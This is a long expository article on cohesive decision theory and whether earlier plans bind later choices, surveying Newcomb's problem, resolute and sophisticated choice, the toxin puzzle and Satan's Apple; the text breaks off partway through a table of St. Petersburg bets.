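# Cohesive decision theory and the binding force of earlier plans

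## Decision rules, plans and the power to bind oneself

Cohesive decision theory is a rule for choosing under uncertainty. An agent who follows it does what the best overall plan, judged by her initial beliefs and values, would have had her do, even if a different act looks better when she has to choose. The philosopher Christopher Meacham described it in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) as an alternative to standard decision theory, under which an agent weighs the acts open to her by what she believes and wants now. The two rules usually lead to the same behaviour, so the dispute is about the cases where they differ.

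One exception comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper. An agent looks into two transparent boxes and then takes either the left-hand box or both. The right-hand box always holds $1,000. The left-hand box holds $1,000,000 if a highly reliable predictor foresaw that she would take that box alone, and otherwise it is empty. Once she has looked, taking both is worth $1,000 more, whether or not the million is there. But before the prediction is made, her best plan is to take only the left-hand box, whatever she sees in it, because people who will act that way almost always find the million, while people who will take both almost always find the box empty. She has made no mistake in the meantime and still wants only money, so the only change is that she has seen what the boxes hold. Does a plan that was best earlier give her a reason to act on it once she knows more?

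### Credence, utility and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Her credences in a set of possibilities that exclude one another and leave nothing out should add up to 1. The standard rule for revising credences is conditionalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes it in two steps. She first drops to zero her credence in every possibility that the new evidence rules out, then scales up the others by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. If she gives three possibilities 1/3 each and learns that the third is false, the other two rise to 1/2 each. The ratio between her credences in two possibilities stays the same if the evidence fits both. Under this rule, her credence in A after learning E is her earlier credence in A conditional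 on E, cr(A | E) = cr(A and E) / cr(E).

Utility is a number for how much the agent values a possibility. It need not be selfish, and it need not be money, though the examples below assume for simplicity that she cares about dollars alone and values each dollar equally. The expected utility of an act is then an average of the utilities of the ways things might turn out, weighted by how likely each one is if she performs the act. Meacham writes it in a general form:

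EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) · u(w)

The sum runs over every possibility w, and u(w) is the utility of w. The expression cr(w : a) stands for the agent's credence in w on the supposition that she performs act a. The kind of supposition is deliberately left open because there is more than one.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) fills the blank with conditional credence, cr(w | a). The agent treats her own act as evidence and scores it by how things probably stand given that she performs it. Causal decision theory (CDT) fills the blank with her credence in w *imaged* on a, a technique David Lewis introduced in 1976. Conditionalizing on a proposition removes the worlds where it is false and scales up the credences of the rest. Imaging instead moves the credence of each world where the proposition is false to the most similar world where it is true. *Imaging Uncertainty* (Eva and Hartmann 2017) repeats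 Lewis's own illustration, in which three worlds have credence 1/3 each, the proposition is true in the first two, and the second is more similar to the third than the first is. Conditionalizing gives the first two worlds credence 1/2 each, while imaging gives them 1/3 and 2/3, because all of the third world's credence moves to the second.

For a decision, the nearest world is the one that keeps fixed everything the act cannot influence, including the past. Imaging therefore tracks what the act would cause, while conditional credence tracks what it would be evidence of. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) illustrates the difference with a gene that makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Smokers are more likely to carry the gene, so they may fare worse on average than non-smokers even if smoking harms nobody. EDT evaluates smoking by how people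 who smoke fare, while CDT evaluates it by how people would fare if something made them smoke.

Versions of causal decision theory differ over how much is settled about what would happen if the agent performed a given act, as J. Dimitri Gallow explains in *Counterfactual decision theory is causal decision theory*. Some causal theorists assume that every act has a definite outcome, while others assume only definite chances of outcomes. The versions agree on Newcomb's problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. The choice between them makes little difference to the debate over plans.

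### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that made the difference between EDT and CDT famous, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. It resembles the case of the transparent boxes, except that the agent cannot see into the box that may hold the million. She can take this opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or together with a box that holds $1,000 ("two-boxing"). The predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

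| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor be right 99% of the time, whichever way people choose. By EDT, one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there, and two-boxing is equally strong evidence that it is not:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
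- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Under CDT, the predictor's accuracy does not affect which act is better. Let p be the agent's credence that the million is in the box. Imaging on one-boxing shifts her credence from worlds where she two-boxes to worlds where she one-boxes with the same contents in the box, because her act has no influence on the contents. This leaves p unchanged, as does imaging on two-boxing. One-boxing therefore has an expected payoff of $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing has an expected payoff of $1,000,000 × p plus $1,000. Two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever p is and whatever the predictor predicted.

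With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher evidential score whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, so the conflict does not require a nearly infallible predictor.

Each camp tends to find its own answer obvious. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who takes only the opaque box leaves with a million. Two-boxers reply that those people were lucky to have a full box in front of them. Wolfgang Schwarz supports this reply in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* by imagining a friend who helped to fill the boxes and can signal which choice would pay more. She would signal "both" whether the opaque box was empty or full. The agent knows this advice in advance, so it seems she should follow it even if no such friend exists.

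There is still no consensus on Newcomb's problem. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, blames this on discussing the problem without asking how a predictor could work. Neal argues that moderately good prediction needs only ordinary statistical patterns, and that in those realistic versions an agent should take both boxes. A nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thinking. The agent then could not tell whether she was the person or the simulation, and if she might be the simulation, her choice might well cause the million to be there. Neal concludes that in this case even causal decision theory favours taking only one box.

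Each theory can also conflict with itself over time, which matters more for the question about plans. Schwarz sets an exercise, based on an observation by Brian Skyrms, in which the predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays a fee of $100,000. An evidential decision theorist pays, because she foresees that she will take both boxes once she knows the contents, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. With the 99% predictor, paying and then one-boxing in ignorance has an expected payoff of $890,000, while letting the predictor open the box has one of $11,000. She gives up a large sum to avoid learning something true, only because of what she would do once she knew it.

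Causal decision theorists face a parallel difficulty if the agent has time to prepare before the prediction. Training herself to be a one-boxer would then *cause* the predictor to put the million in the box, so she has good reason to do it. But when she later chooses, two-boxing still pays $1,000 more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes one response, which is that it is rational to cultivate the disposition to one-box but irrational to act on it. Nearly all of the later debate is about whether this position is stable.

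### Trees, plans and acts

A decision tree is a diagram of the choices an agent may face, in which earlier choices and events determine which later ones arise. Suppose a trader can rent a market stall for $20 or stay at home. If she rents it, she sees the morning's weather before choosing whether to load her van with ice cream or umbrellas. On a dry day ice cream brings in $100 and umbrellas $10. On a wet day ice cream brings in nothing and umbrellas $60. Her credence in each kind of weather is 1/2.

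An *act* is a single branch at a single choice point, such as loading the ice cream on a dry morning. A *plan* settles what to do at every choice point she might reach. She has five plans, including staying at home. The best is to rent the stall and take ice cream if it is dry and umbrellas if it is wet, which has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $60 − $20 = $60. Taking ice cream regardless of the weather has an expected value of $30, taking umbrellas regardless $15, and staying at home $0. Taking umbrellas if it is dry and ice cream if it is wet has an expected value of −$15.

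Meacham's definitions fully generalize this idea. A decision problem consists of an agent's current credences, her utilities and the acts available to her. A *comprehensive strategy* is a function that assigns one available act to every possible decision problem, so it is a plan for every decision tree, not only the one she is in.

When the trader sees a dry morning and asks afresh what would be best, the answer is ice cream, as she planned. Leaving aside the rent, the value of her plan is the sum, over each kind of weather, of her earlier credence in that weather times the expected utility of what she would do in it. The act that maximizes the "dry" term is the one that looks best to her once she has conditionalized on its being dry, so she can build the best plan by picking the best act on each branch separately. The economist Peter Hammond proved a more general result, summarised in the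 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*: only an agent who meets all the standard Bayesian requirements can count on being able to carry out whichever path through a tree looks best at the start.

The argument for the trader relies on the weather being independent of her plans. That assumption fails with the transparent boxes, because how likely the agent is to see a million depends on what she would do on seeing it. She therefore can't count on finding the best plan by choosing the best act on each branch separately. Choosing that way leads her to take both boxes whatever she sees. If the predictor is 99% accurate, that plan is worth $11,000 before the prediction, while the plan of taking only the left-hand box whatever she sees is worth $990,000. There are also two mixed plans. If she would take only the left-hand box when it is full and both when it is empty, either prediction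 would be correct, and Meacham supposes that a stingy predictor leaves her box empty. If she would do the reverse, no prediction could be correct, and the rules of the case exclude her.

### Ulysses and the mast

To bind oneself is to commit now, irrevocably, to a future course of action. The standard example is Ulysses, who must sail past the Sirens on his way home to Ithaca. His decision tree has two choice points. At the first, he can have the crew tie him to the mast, which gets him home with some humiliation, or he can sail unrestrained. If he sails unrestrained, he will hear the song and then choose between sailing on and staying on the island for good. He would most like to hear the song unrestrained and sail on, but he knows he won't sail on, because once he hears the Sirens he will want to stay. He therefore chooses to be tied to the mast.

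Ulysses reasons here as a *sophisticated* chooser, one who decides now based on what he predicts he will choose later. Philosophers have also defended *resolute* choice, which means keeping, without any rope, to the plan that looked best at the outset. The rope works by removing an option. Other precommitment devices, such as a penalty for backing out, change the incentives instead. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* treats both as helpful ways to change the situation an agent will later face. Meacham distinguishes having extra options of this kind from having extra willpower. Most people think Ulysses chose wisely given what he expected of himself, but some still fault him as an agent over time because he ends up with less than he could have had if his later self had kept to the plan.

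The song changes Ulysses's values, so any conflict between his earlier and later selves is about whose wants should count. Meacham gives the example of someone who cares only about the happiness of sentient beings but expects to care one day only about money. Her present plan for her later years differs from what she will choose when they arrive. Plans and acts can also differ because of defects in memory or self-control. Someone who knows that a coin landed heads, but will have forgotten it by the time she can bet, would like her later self to bet on heads anyway. An alcoholic's best plan may be to go to the bar and not drink, though she expects to drink if she goes.

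None of this explains the case of the transparent boxes, where the agent's best plan and best act differ even if she conditionalizes on everything she learns, keeps the same utilities throughout, and has no real doubt that she will follow her own decision rule. Her earlier and later standpoints differ only in information, and people usually regard gaining information as an improvement.

She too would accept an offer to bind her, in this case to taking the left-hand box alone. Under EDT she would accept at any time before she looked, and under CDT as long as the offer came before the prediction. If nothing binds her, she can gain a certain $1,000 by abandoning a plan she had excellent grounds to adopt. She still has all the evidence she had then, and more, and sticking to the plan will not fill an empty box. But the predictor was looking for exactly this readiness to abandon the plan, and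 agents who have it hardly ever see the million.

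## 1955–1994: accounts of keeping to a plan without being forced

Long before Meacham proposed his rule, economists and philosophers asked whether an agent should keep to an earlier plan when nothing forces her to. This question belongs to a family of problems, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, in which a person's choices each seem to suit her concerns but together serve her badly.

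### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

In the mid-1950s the economist Robert Strotz studied a consumer who plans her spending over some future period and then departs from the plan, although her income and her later wishes turn out just as she expected. He described two kinds of agent. A naive agent doesn't notice the conflict between her plan and her later wishes, and at each choice she adopts whatever plan looks best at the time. A sophisticated agent, like Ulysses, rejects every plan she expects to abandon and picks the best of the rest. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* reviews the work that followed Strotz's.

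Peter Hammond coined the term "sophisticated choice" in 1976. His example of a person tempted by an addictive drug has the same structure as Ulysses's voyage. She becomes an addict if she is naive but never touches the drug if she is sophisticated.

The philosopher McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, added resolute choice, in which the agent's judgement at the start settles her later choices too. McClennen had in mind agents whose preferences violate expected utility theory, who can run into the conflict without any change of taste. One of his trees, which adapts a problem from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, has two choice points:

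- At the first, the agent can cash out or continue. Cashing out gives her a 34% chance of $2,401 and a 66% chance of $1.
- If she continues, there is a 66% chance that she gets nothing and the game ends. Otherwise she chooses between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 with probability 33/34 and nothing with probability 1/34.

Offered only the second choice, she prefers the certain $2,400. From the start of the tree, though, continuing and then gambling gives her a 33% chance of $2,500 (0.34 × 33/34), while continuing and then taking the certain money gives her a 34% chance of $2,400. She prefers the 33% chance of $2,500 to both the 34% chance of $2,400 and cashing out. Cashing out is better than the 34% chance of $2,400 because it pays a dollar more whatever happens.

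| | First choice | Second choice, if she reaches it | What she faces overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Continues, meaning to gamble | Takes the $2,400 | 34% chance of $2,400, otherwise nothing |
| Sophisticated | Cashes out | None | 34% chance of $2,401, otherwise $1 |
| Resolute | Continues, meaning to gamble | Gambles | 33% chance of $2,500, otherwise nothing |

The naive agent in effect wastes a dollar. The sophisticated agent keeps the dollar but gives up the plan she likes best, because she expects not to carry it out. Only the resolute agent gets the prospect she ranked first, but to get it she has to gamble at a point where she would take the money if she were choosing afresh.

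Someone who maximizes expected utility can't have these preferences. If she prefers $2,400 to the gamble, then u($2,400) > 33/34 × u($2,500) + 1/34 × u($0). Multiplying both sides by 0.34 and adding 0.66 × u($0) to each shows that she also prefers a 34% chance of $2,400 to a 33% chance of $2,500. With the transparent boxes, plan and act conflict even for someone who maximizes expected utility, because what she is likely to see depends on her plan.

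### McClennen's conditions

McClennen compared the three kinds of agent using four conditions, which Lotito states formally. The conditions concern the plans an agent finds "acceptable", by whatever standard she uses.

- **Simple reduction:** if every plan takes only a single choice at the start, a plan is acceptable if and only if the lottery over outcomes that it yields is acceptable.
- **Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence:** a plan is acceptable in a decision tree if and only if it is acceptable in the one-shot version of the tree, where a single choice at the start puts the whole plan into effect.
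- **Dynamic consistency:** at any later choice point from which she can still carry out an initially acceptable plan, the continuations she finds acceptable are exactly the continuations of the plans she found acceptable at the outset.
- **Separability:** a continuation is acceptable at a later choice point if and only if it would be acceptable in a new problem that began there, with the same options but no history.

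An agent with the preferences in the example can't meet all four conditions. The naive agent violates dynamic consistency. The sophisticated agent violates coincidence, because she would choose the gambling plan if a single choice put the whole plan into effect, but rejects it when she has to carry it out herself. The resolute agent violates separability.

Resolute choice therefore requires that the plan the agent prefers at the outset match her choice in the one-shot version of the problem, and that her preferred plan not change along the way. She can meet both requirements without maximizing expected utility by her prior credences, for example by ranking lotteries by their worst prize. Cohesive decision theory is more specific, because it ranks plans by expected utility and always uses the agent's initial credences, whether or not she ever made a resolution.

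Separability is plausible, so a defender of resolute choice has to explain why an agent may violate it. The economist Mark Machina, who defended a similar view in 1989, argued that a risk the agent has already run still matters after she has escaped it. On this view, at the second choice she has borne a 66% chance of leaving with nothing, so she is still comparing a 33% chance of $2,500 with a 34% chance of $2,400. This defence suits people who care about the risks they have run, but it helps less with the transparent boxes, where the agent cares only about how much money she ends up with.

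### Gauthier on assurances and threats

David Gauthier approached the problem through moral philosophy. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he held that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect at least as much utility from her choices as she would with any other disposition (quoted in Greene 2018, *Success-First Decision Theories*). He also held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

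Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) turned to particular commitments. Two farmers would each do better by harvesting together than alone, and one farmer's crops ripen first. His neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and will help him only if he sincerely assures her that he will help in return. He is about to sell his farm and move to Florida, so his reputation doesn't matter, and he is indifferent to how she fares. Once she has helped him, helping her would only leave him worse off. If he always chooses whatever is best from the moment of choice onward, he knows in advance that he won't help her, so he can't give a sincere assurance and he harvests alone.

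Gauthier denies that the farmer has done as well as a rational person in his position can. A lack of talent for deception may limit what the farmer can do, but being rational does not, since a rational person is simply someone who chooses for good reasons among the acts open to him. Gauthier concludes that a way of deliberating should be judged by all its effects, including the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance.

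An agent can still give a foolish assurance. On Gauthier's account, she should keep an assurance if she expects to end up at least as well off as if she had given none. Suppose she offers $100 for something worth more than that to her, and then realizes that the owner would have accepted $50. She should pay, because she is still better off than without the deal. But if she promises to meet someone whatever happens, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview, she may break the promise.

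Threats usually fail this test. A farmer may threaten to stop maintaining a shared lane unless his neighbour does her part. If she ignores him, carrying out the threat leaves him worse off than if he had kept quiet and maintained the lane alone. Gauthier had earlier defended deterrence by arguing that if it was rational to make a threat, it is rational to carry it out. He now thought this ignored the agent's later knowledge that making the threat had turned out to be a mistake.

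The same reasoning rules out some assurances that look worthwhile in advance. In one of Gauthier's examples, exchanging help is worth 8 to the first farmer with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, while harvesting alone is worth 5. Promising to return the help whatever happens has an expected value of 6.4, so it is the better plan at the outset. But if he is unlucky, keeping his word gets him 0 instead of 5, and by the test he should break it. He can therefore sincerely promise help only if his luck is good. The neighbour expects 8 from that promise and gets 9 by not helping, so she declines.

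Gauthier's partial remedy is to assess whole policies. An agent may keep a commitment at a loss to herself if it belongs to a general policy that leaves her better off than having no such policy. This remedy doesn't cover an "apocalyptic" threat, because carrying it out would harm her more than the whole policy could benefit her.

Under cohesive decision theory, an agent should follow the plan that was best at the outset, even after bad luck. Gauthier's test differs in the transparent boxes case. Suppose the agent has committed herself to taking only the left-hand box. If the test is applied to this commitment alone, she should keep to it if she sees the million, but take both boxes if the left-hand one is empty, since otherwise she would leave with nothing. The stingy predictor leaves the left-hand box empty for agents who would do this.

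### Bratman on the stability of intentions

Michael Bratman started from ordinary planning. People have limited time to think and need to coordinate with one another, so an intention is of little use to them unless they tend not to reconsider it. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman emphasizes that much of this tendency is habit, and that a person who has settled a question often just doesn't reopen it. He assesses such habits by their consequences, and a person who follows a good habit can be rational even when reopening the question would have led to a better result. He restricts this approach to avoid "rule worship", J. J. C. Smart's term for following a useful rule even when breaking it would be better.

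Keeping to a plan is harder to justify after one has reconsidered it. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), Bratman imagines someone who wants to work after dinner and adopts a policy of drinking only one glass of wine. During dinner she briefly values a second glass more than refusing it. The usefulness of stable policies creates a presumption in favour of refusing, but Bratman thinks a present preference for something else normally overrides it. This case is an exception because she knows she would later regret drinking the second glass and would be glad if she had refused it.

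Holton's *Strength of Will* (2009) offers a counterexample to this appeal to regret. Yuri loves two women and vows commitment to whichever he is with. He would be rational to commit to one and stay with her. But if he is contented by nature he will regret neither choice, and if he is discontented he will regret both, so the condition isn't met.

### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) devised the case that divides these accounts most clearly. A billionaire shows someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether she has the intention. She will have the money hours before she is due to drink, and is then free to change her mind. The contract forbids tricks such as hiring a killer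 to enforce the plan or a hypnotist to implant the intention.

Kavka also separates the case from Newcomb's problem. The person offered the money has no evidence that winners are the ones who drink the toxin. Either she is the first to receive the offer, or past winners drank less often than past losers.

She would gladly accept a day's illness for a million. But by the afternoon, drinking can't affect whether she is paid, so she expects not to drink, and she can hardly intend to do something she expects not to do. Kavka concludes that an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act itself. She has excellent reasons to *intend* to drink but no reason to *drink*. In his view, people can't intend whatever they like, just as they can't believe whatever they like.

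Gauthier thinks the agent in the toxin puzzle should drink the toxin. If she forms the intention to drink it and carries it out, she is ill for a day and a millionaire, which is better than never having formed the intention. He points out that she would be willing to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to release the toxin into her mouth in the morning, if this convinced the donor. Deciding to drink would earn her the same money without the unpleasant night. An opponent can agree that this would be better but deny that she can do it, because drinking will be irrational when the time comes. Gauthier replies that on this view a rational agent has to outwit her own rationality.

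Bratman disagrees with Gauthier about the toxin case, even though he accepts the principle that, as Holton summarises it, people shouldn't form an intention that they now believe they should rationally revise when the time comes. This principle is no obstacle for Gauthier, because he thinks drinking the toxin will be rational. Bratman's condition about regret counts against drinking, because someone who leaves the toxin alone will have both the money and her health, and nothing to regret. For the same reason, his account doesn't support leaving the extra $1,000 behind when the million is in plain view.

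### Why should the later self comply?

When the time comes to act, the agent is free to deviate from the plan, prefers to, and already has any benefit it could bring her. Hinchman (2017) asks why her perspective at that point shouldn't determine what is rational for her. Holton worries that strong resolution then gives her agency too small a role, as if she were a machine running a fixed plan. The economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra modelled the agent as a collection of decision makers, one at each choice point, and regarded a plan she knows she won't want to complete as self-deceiving.

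On Holton's account, a resolution combines an intention to do something with a second intention not to let the first be deflected, but the second intention may not help. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, objects that whatever tempts a person to drop the first intention will tempt her equally to drop the second, because she has to reconsider before she can rationally give in.

McClennen replies on pragmatic grounds that rationality should be "a positive capacity, not a liability" (quoted in Greene), and that resolute agents can carry out plans that sophisticated agents have to give up. He can also say that the objection assumes separability, since it treats as decisive what the later self would prefer in a fresh problem. But this won't persuade someone who finds separability more plausible than resolute choice. The money in his example doesn't settle the matter either, because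 the sophisticated agent also avoids throwing away a dollar. The resolute agent does better only by her initial ranking, and the dispute is about whether that ranking should still govern her.

Gauthier argues that nobody can keep the benefits of sincerity while planning to deviate. If the farmer's reason to return the help will be outweighed when the time comes, he already knows this and can't sincerely promise to return it. This holds even if the weight of the reason changes by then, since he can foresee the change. An opponent of Gauthier can still say that the farmer should make himself believe, falsely, that returning the help is rational. Gauthier admits that this position is formally consistent but objects that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating, which an alternative account avoids. That is a reason to prefer his account, but an opponent can accept that being rational sometimes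 leaves people worse off. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, rejects Gauthier's solution and denies that the arguments for it show that a rational intention makes the intended act rational.

Both replies also depend on the agent having committed herself beforehand. Someone who first hears of Newcomb's predictor when the boxes are already in front of her has had no chance to commit. Greene points out that, on McClennen's account, she should then take both boxes. Gauthier's test for keeping commitments gives her no reason to do otherwise, because she has no commitment to keep.

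## 2004: Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne on infinite sequences of choices

McClennen and Gauthier both counted it against a theory of rational choice if its followers lose out because they can't keep to a plan. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) defended causal decision theory against this complaint, using cases where the losses are much worse. Their agents always choose as the theory recommends, and together those choices ruin them. On their view, such agents are perfectly rational and lack only the power to bind themselves.

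### Satan's Apple

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take whichever she likes. If she takes finitely many, she suffers no penalty. If she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden, though she still gets to eat what she took. Meacham later assigned sizes and values to the example. The first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Each piece is worth its size to Eve, so the whole apple is worth 1, and expulsion is worth −10.

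| What Eve takes | Utility |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The first piece only | 1/2 |
| The first ten pieces | 1023/1024 |
| Every piece except the first | −9 1/2 |
| Every piece | −9 |

Satan advises Eve to think about one piece at a time, starting with the first. If she takes only finitely many of the others, taking this one gains her 1/2 and brings no penalty. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will have to leave whether or not she takes this one, so she may as well have the extra 1/2. Taking the piece therefore *dominates* refusing it, meaning it is better whatever she does about the rest. The same argument applies to the second piece, with a gain of 1/4, and to every later piece. Eve is persuaded, takes them all, and ends up nine units worse off than if she had taken none.

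Unlike Ulysses's preferences, Eve's preferences about the apple and the Garden stay the same throughout. She also knows the rules from the start.

### Choosing all the pieces at once

Arntzenius and colleagues treat two readings of the story separately. In the first, Eve chooses her complete set of pieces all at once. Satan is right that taking the first piece dominates refusing it, but it doesn't follow that she should choose a set that contains it.

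The inference is tempting because it works when there are finitely many options. Someone choosing an outfit from a finite wardrobe might have green trousers that go better than any other pair with every combination of shirt, shoes and socks. Since there are finitely many outfits, at least one is best. An outfit without the green trousers can't be best, because she could improve it by swapping them in. So she should choose an outfit that includes them.

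Eve has infinitely many sets of pieces to choose from, and none is best. She can improve on any finite set by adding a piece, and on any infinite set by taking nothing. The proof about the trousers assumes that a best option exists, so it doesn't apply here. Arntzenius and colleagues therefore reach the first of their two theses: "In infinite cases, rationality does not require one to choose one's dominant options."

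Eve has no single right choice, but she can rank the sets, and the ranking gives her some guidance. No finite set is worth quite 1, but she can get as close to 1 as she likes, so she should take some large finite number of pieces. Meacham makes this more precise with a convention that lets an agent choose any option within a tiny margin of the limit. Twenty pieces would bring Eve within a millionth of a unit. If the value of the options grows without limit, as when God lets someone name the length of her life and each extra year is worth as much as the last, the agent can't aim to get close to the top. Arntzenius and colleagues think that we can then say only which choices are more rational than others.

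### Choosing one piece at a time

Now suppose that Satan offers the pieces one at a time, the first after a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so that he has offered all of them after two minutes. What Eve should do depends on whether she can bind herself and on how she expects each choice to influence later ones.

If she can bind herself, she might commit at the start to taking the first million pieces and no more. Since she can't reconsider afterwards, her position is the same as when she chooses a whole set at once. There is no best commitment, but there are plenty of very good ones.

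If she can't bind herself, her choice about the first piece may still influence her later choices. If taking it would cause her to take all the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse all the rest, she is in effect choosing between −9 and 0, and she should refuse. A weaker influence can also make refusing the better choice. If taking a piece affected nothing else except her chance of expulsion, she should refuse it whenever it raised that chance by more than a tenth of the piece's size. That is 5 percentage points for the first piece and about 0.01 percentage points for the tenth.

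The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out that the influence has to be extremely robust. Suppose that after Eve refuses a piece, she has only a one in ten million chance of accepting each later piece, independently of the others. The chance that she refuses all the remaining pieces is 0.9999999 multiplied by itself without end, which is zero. This is true however many pieces have gone by, so with probability 1 she accepts infinitely many pieces and has to leave the Garden. Binding fails for the same reason if there is a fixed, independent chance of departing from the plan at each choice. It would still work if those chances shrank quickly enough, for instance by half each time, because the expected number of departures would then be finite.

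In the remaining case, Eve can't bind herself and is sure at every stage that her present choice has no influence on later ones. She can then treat the later choices as fixed, and Satan's reasoning about each piece is correct. If she is going to take infinitely many other pieces, refusing this one won't save her, and if she isn't, taking it is harmless. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality therefore requires Eve to take every piece, which gets her expelled.

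They consider whether she could avoid this by making an ordinary plan, such as taking a million pieces and then stopping. But after a million pieces she is free to reconsider, and the next piece is worth having. She should still stop according to Gauthier's test for keeping a commitment, because she ends up with almost 1 if she keeps to the plan and would have ended up with −9 without any plan. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that the plan gives her no reason to refuse the next piece unless it causally constrains her or she values keeping to it for its own sake.

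Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne hold that Eve should never take the whole apple in a single choice, but should take all of it when she chooses piece by piece. In McClennen's terms, they keep separability and give up coincidence, the requirement that a decision tree and its one-shot version get the same verdict. Their second thesis is that rational people who can't bind themselves are liable to suffer because of this inability, not because they are irrational. Meacham later generalised this defence as the Binding Principle in order to argue against it. Under his own rule, Eve should stop at some finite number of pieces.

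### Is a whole sequence of choices irrational?

Arntzenius and colleagues deny that there are irreducibly global norms, which are requirements on a sequence of choices that don't reduce to requirements on the choices in it. They therefore reject the natural reply that Eve's individual choices may be fine but something is wrong with the pattern. They argue that people face particular decisions at particular times, so a norm that applied only to the sequence couldn't motivate anyone. If each of someone's choices is perfectly rational, they see no further grounds in decision theory for criticizing her.

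They support the verdict on Eve by replacing her with infinitely many advisors in separate cubicles. Each advisor cares only about Eve's interests and decides about one piece, and they all decide simultaneously. Advisor 37 is certain that he can't influence the others. We can even suppose that the others have already decided and only his choice remains. He should advise taking piece 37, since this gets Eve a little more apple and makes no difference to whether she stays in the Garden. All the other advisors should do the same, so Eve has to leave, although they all had the same goal and none of them made a mistake.

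The verdict on the advisors is hard to reject, at least for a causal decision theorist. But a defender of resolute choice can accept it and still deny that Eve is like the advisors. Unlike any of them, she can decide about the whole apple before the first offer, and she remembers what she decided. The analogy works only if her earlier decision has no more authority over her than one advisor's opinion has over another's, and that is what the two sides disagree about.

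An evidential decision theorist may reject even the verdict on the advisors. If advisor 37 thinks the others reason as he does, refusing his piece is evidence that they will refuse theirs. Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, don't count this as a reason to refuse. Meacham stipulates that Eve's choices give her no evidence about one another, so in his version the evidential theorist also takes every piece. Bales, in *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*, finds this stipulation contrived, because taking one piece would normally be strong evidence that Eve will take others like it.

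A further example tests the denial of global norms. Fred has to say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions, and wins a big prize if he says "1" infinitely often. He can't bind himself, and he is certain each time that his answer won't influence later ones. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent every time. He says "0" every time and wins nothing.

Arntzenius and colleagues think the example leaves out something important, namely whether Fred can form an intention at the start to say "1" every time, which would presumably make him more likely to win. If he could have formed it and didn't, he made one irrational decision, at the start. If he couldn't, or if he formed the intention and was unlucky, he made none. They note that someone who accepts global norms, as Robert Stalnaker does in discussing a game with imperfect memory, could call Fred's sequence of answers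 irrational even though no single answer was.

An intention would help Fred but not Eve, because he gains nothing by abandoning his, while she gains a piece of apple whenever she abandons hers. Even a slight tendency to keep to an intention can therefore settle Fred's choice. Eve's case is harder for anyone who thinks that ordinary intentions can bind an agent.

### Days in Hell, roubles and coin tosses

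Arntzenius and colleagues use the same ideas to solve several older puzzles. In "Trumped", Donald Trump is in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends one in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. At the end of his day in Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell. He accepts this and every later offer of the same kind, so he spends eternity in Hell while the number of days he is owed in Heaven keeps growing.

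In "Rouble Trouble", Donald pays the Bank of Russia a million dollars for an infinite series of offers, made faster and faster between 12:00 and 1:00. Each time, he receives ten numbered roubles on condition that he burns the lowest-numbered rouble he has. His pile grows by nine every time, but at 1:00 he has nothing, because he burned each rouble at some earlier moment. *An Infinite Decision Puzzle*, by Barrett and Arntzenius, gives an earlier version of the puzzle, in which an agent who makes the greatest possible profit on every transaction ends up worse off than one who makes the least.

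As told, neither story is as troubling as Eve's, because Donald makes the plain mistake of judging each offer as though it were the only one. If he is going to accept infinitely many later offers from the bank, the first is worthless to him, since he will end up with no roubles whether or not he accepts it. "Trumped" doesn't specify what happens if he refuses a day in Hell, so we can't say which deals he should accept.

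In "Trouble in St. Petersburg", which comes from the philosopher Vann McGee, Ivan will toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and he offers Bill an infinite list of bets. Bill values each dollar equally.

| Bet | Bill loses | Bill gains | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if the coin never lands tails | $3 if tails first comes up on toss 1 | $1.50 |
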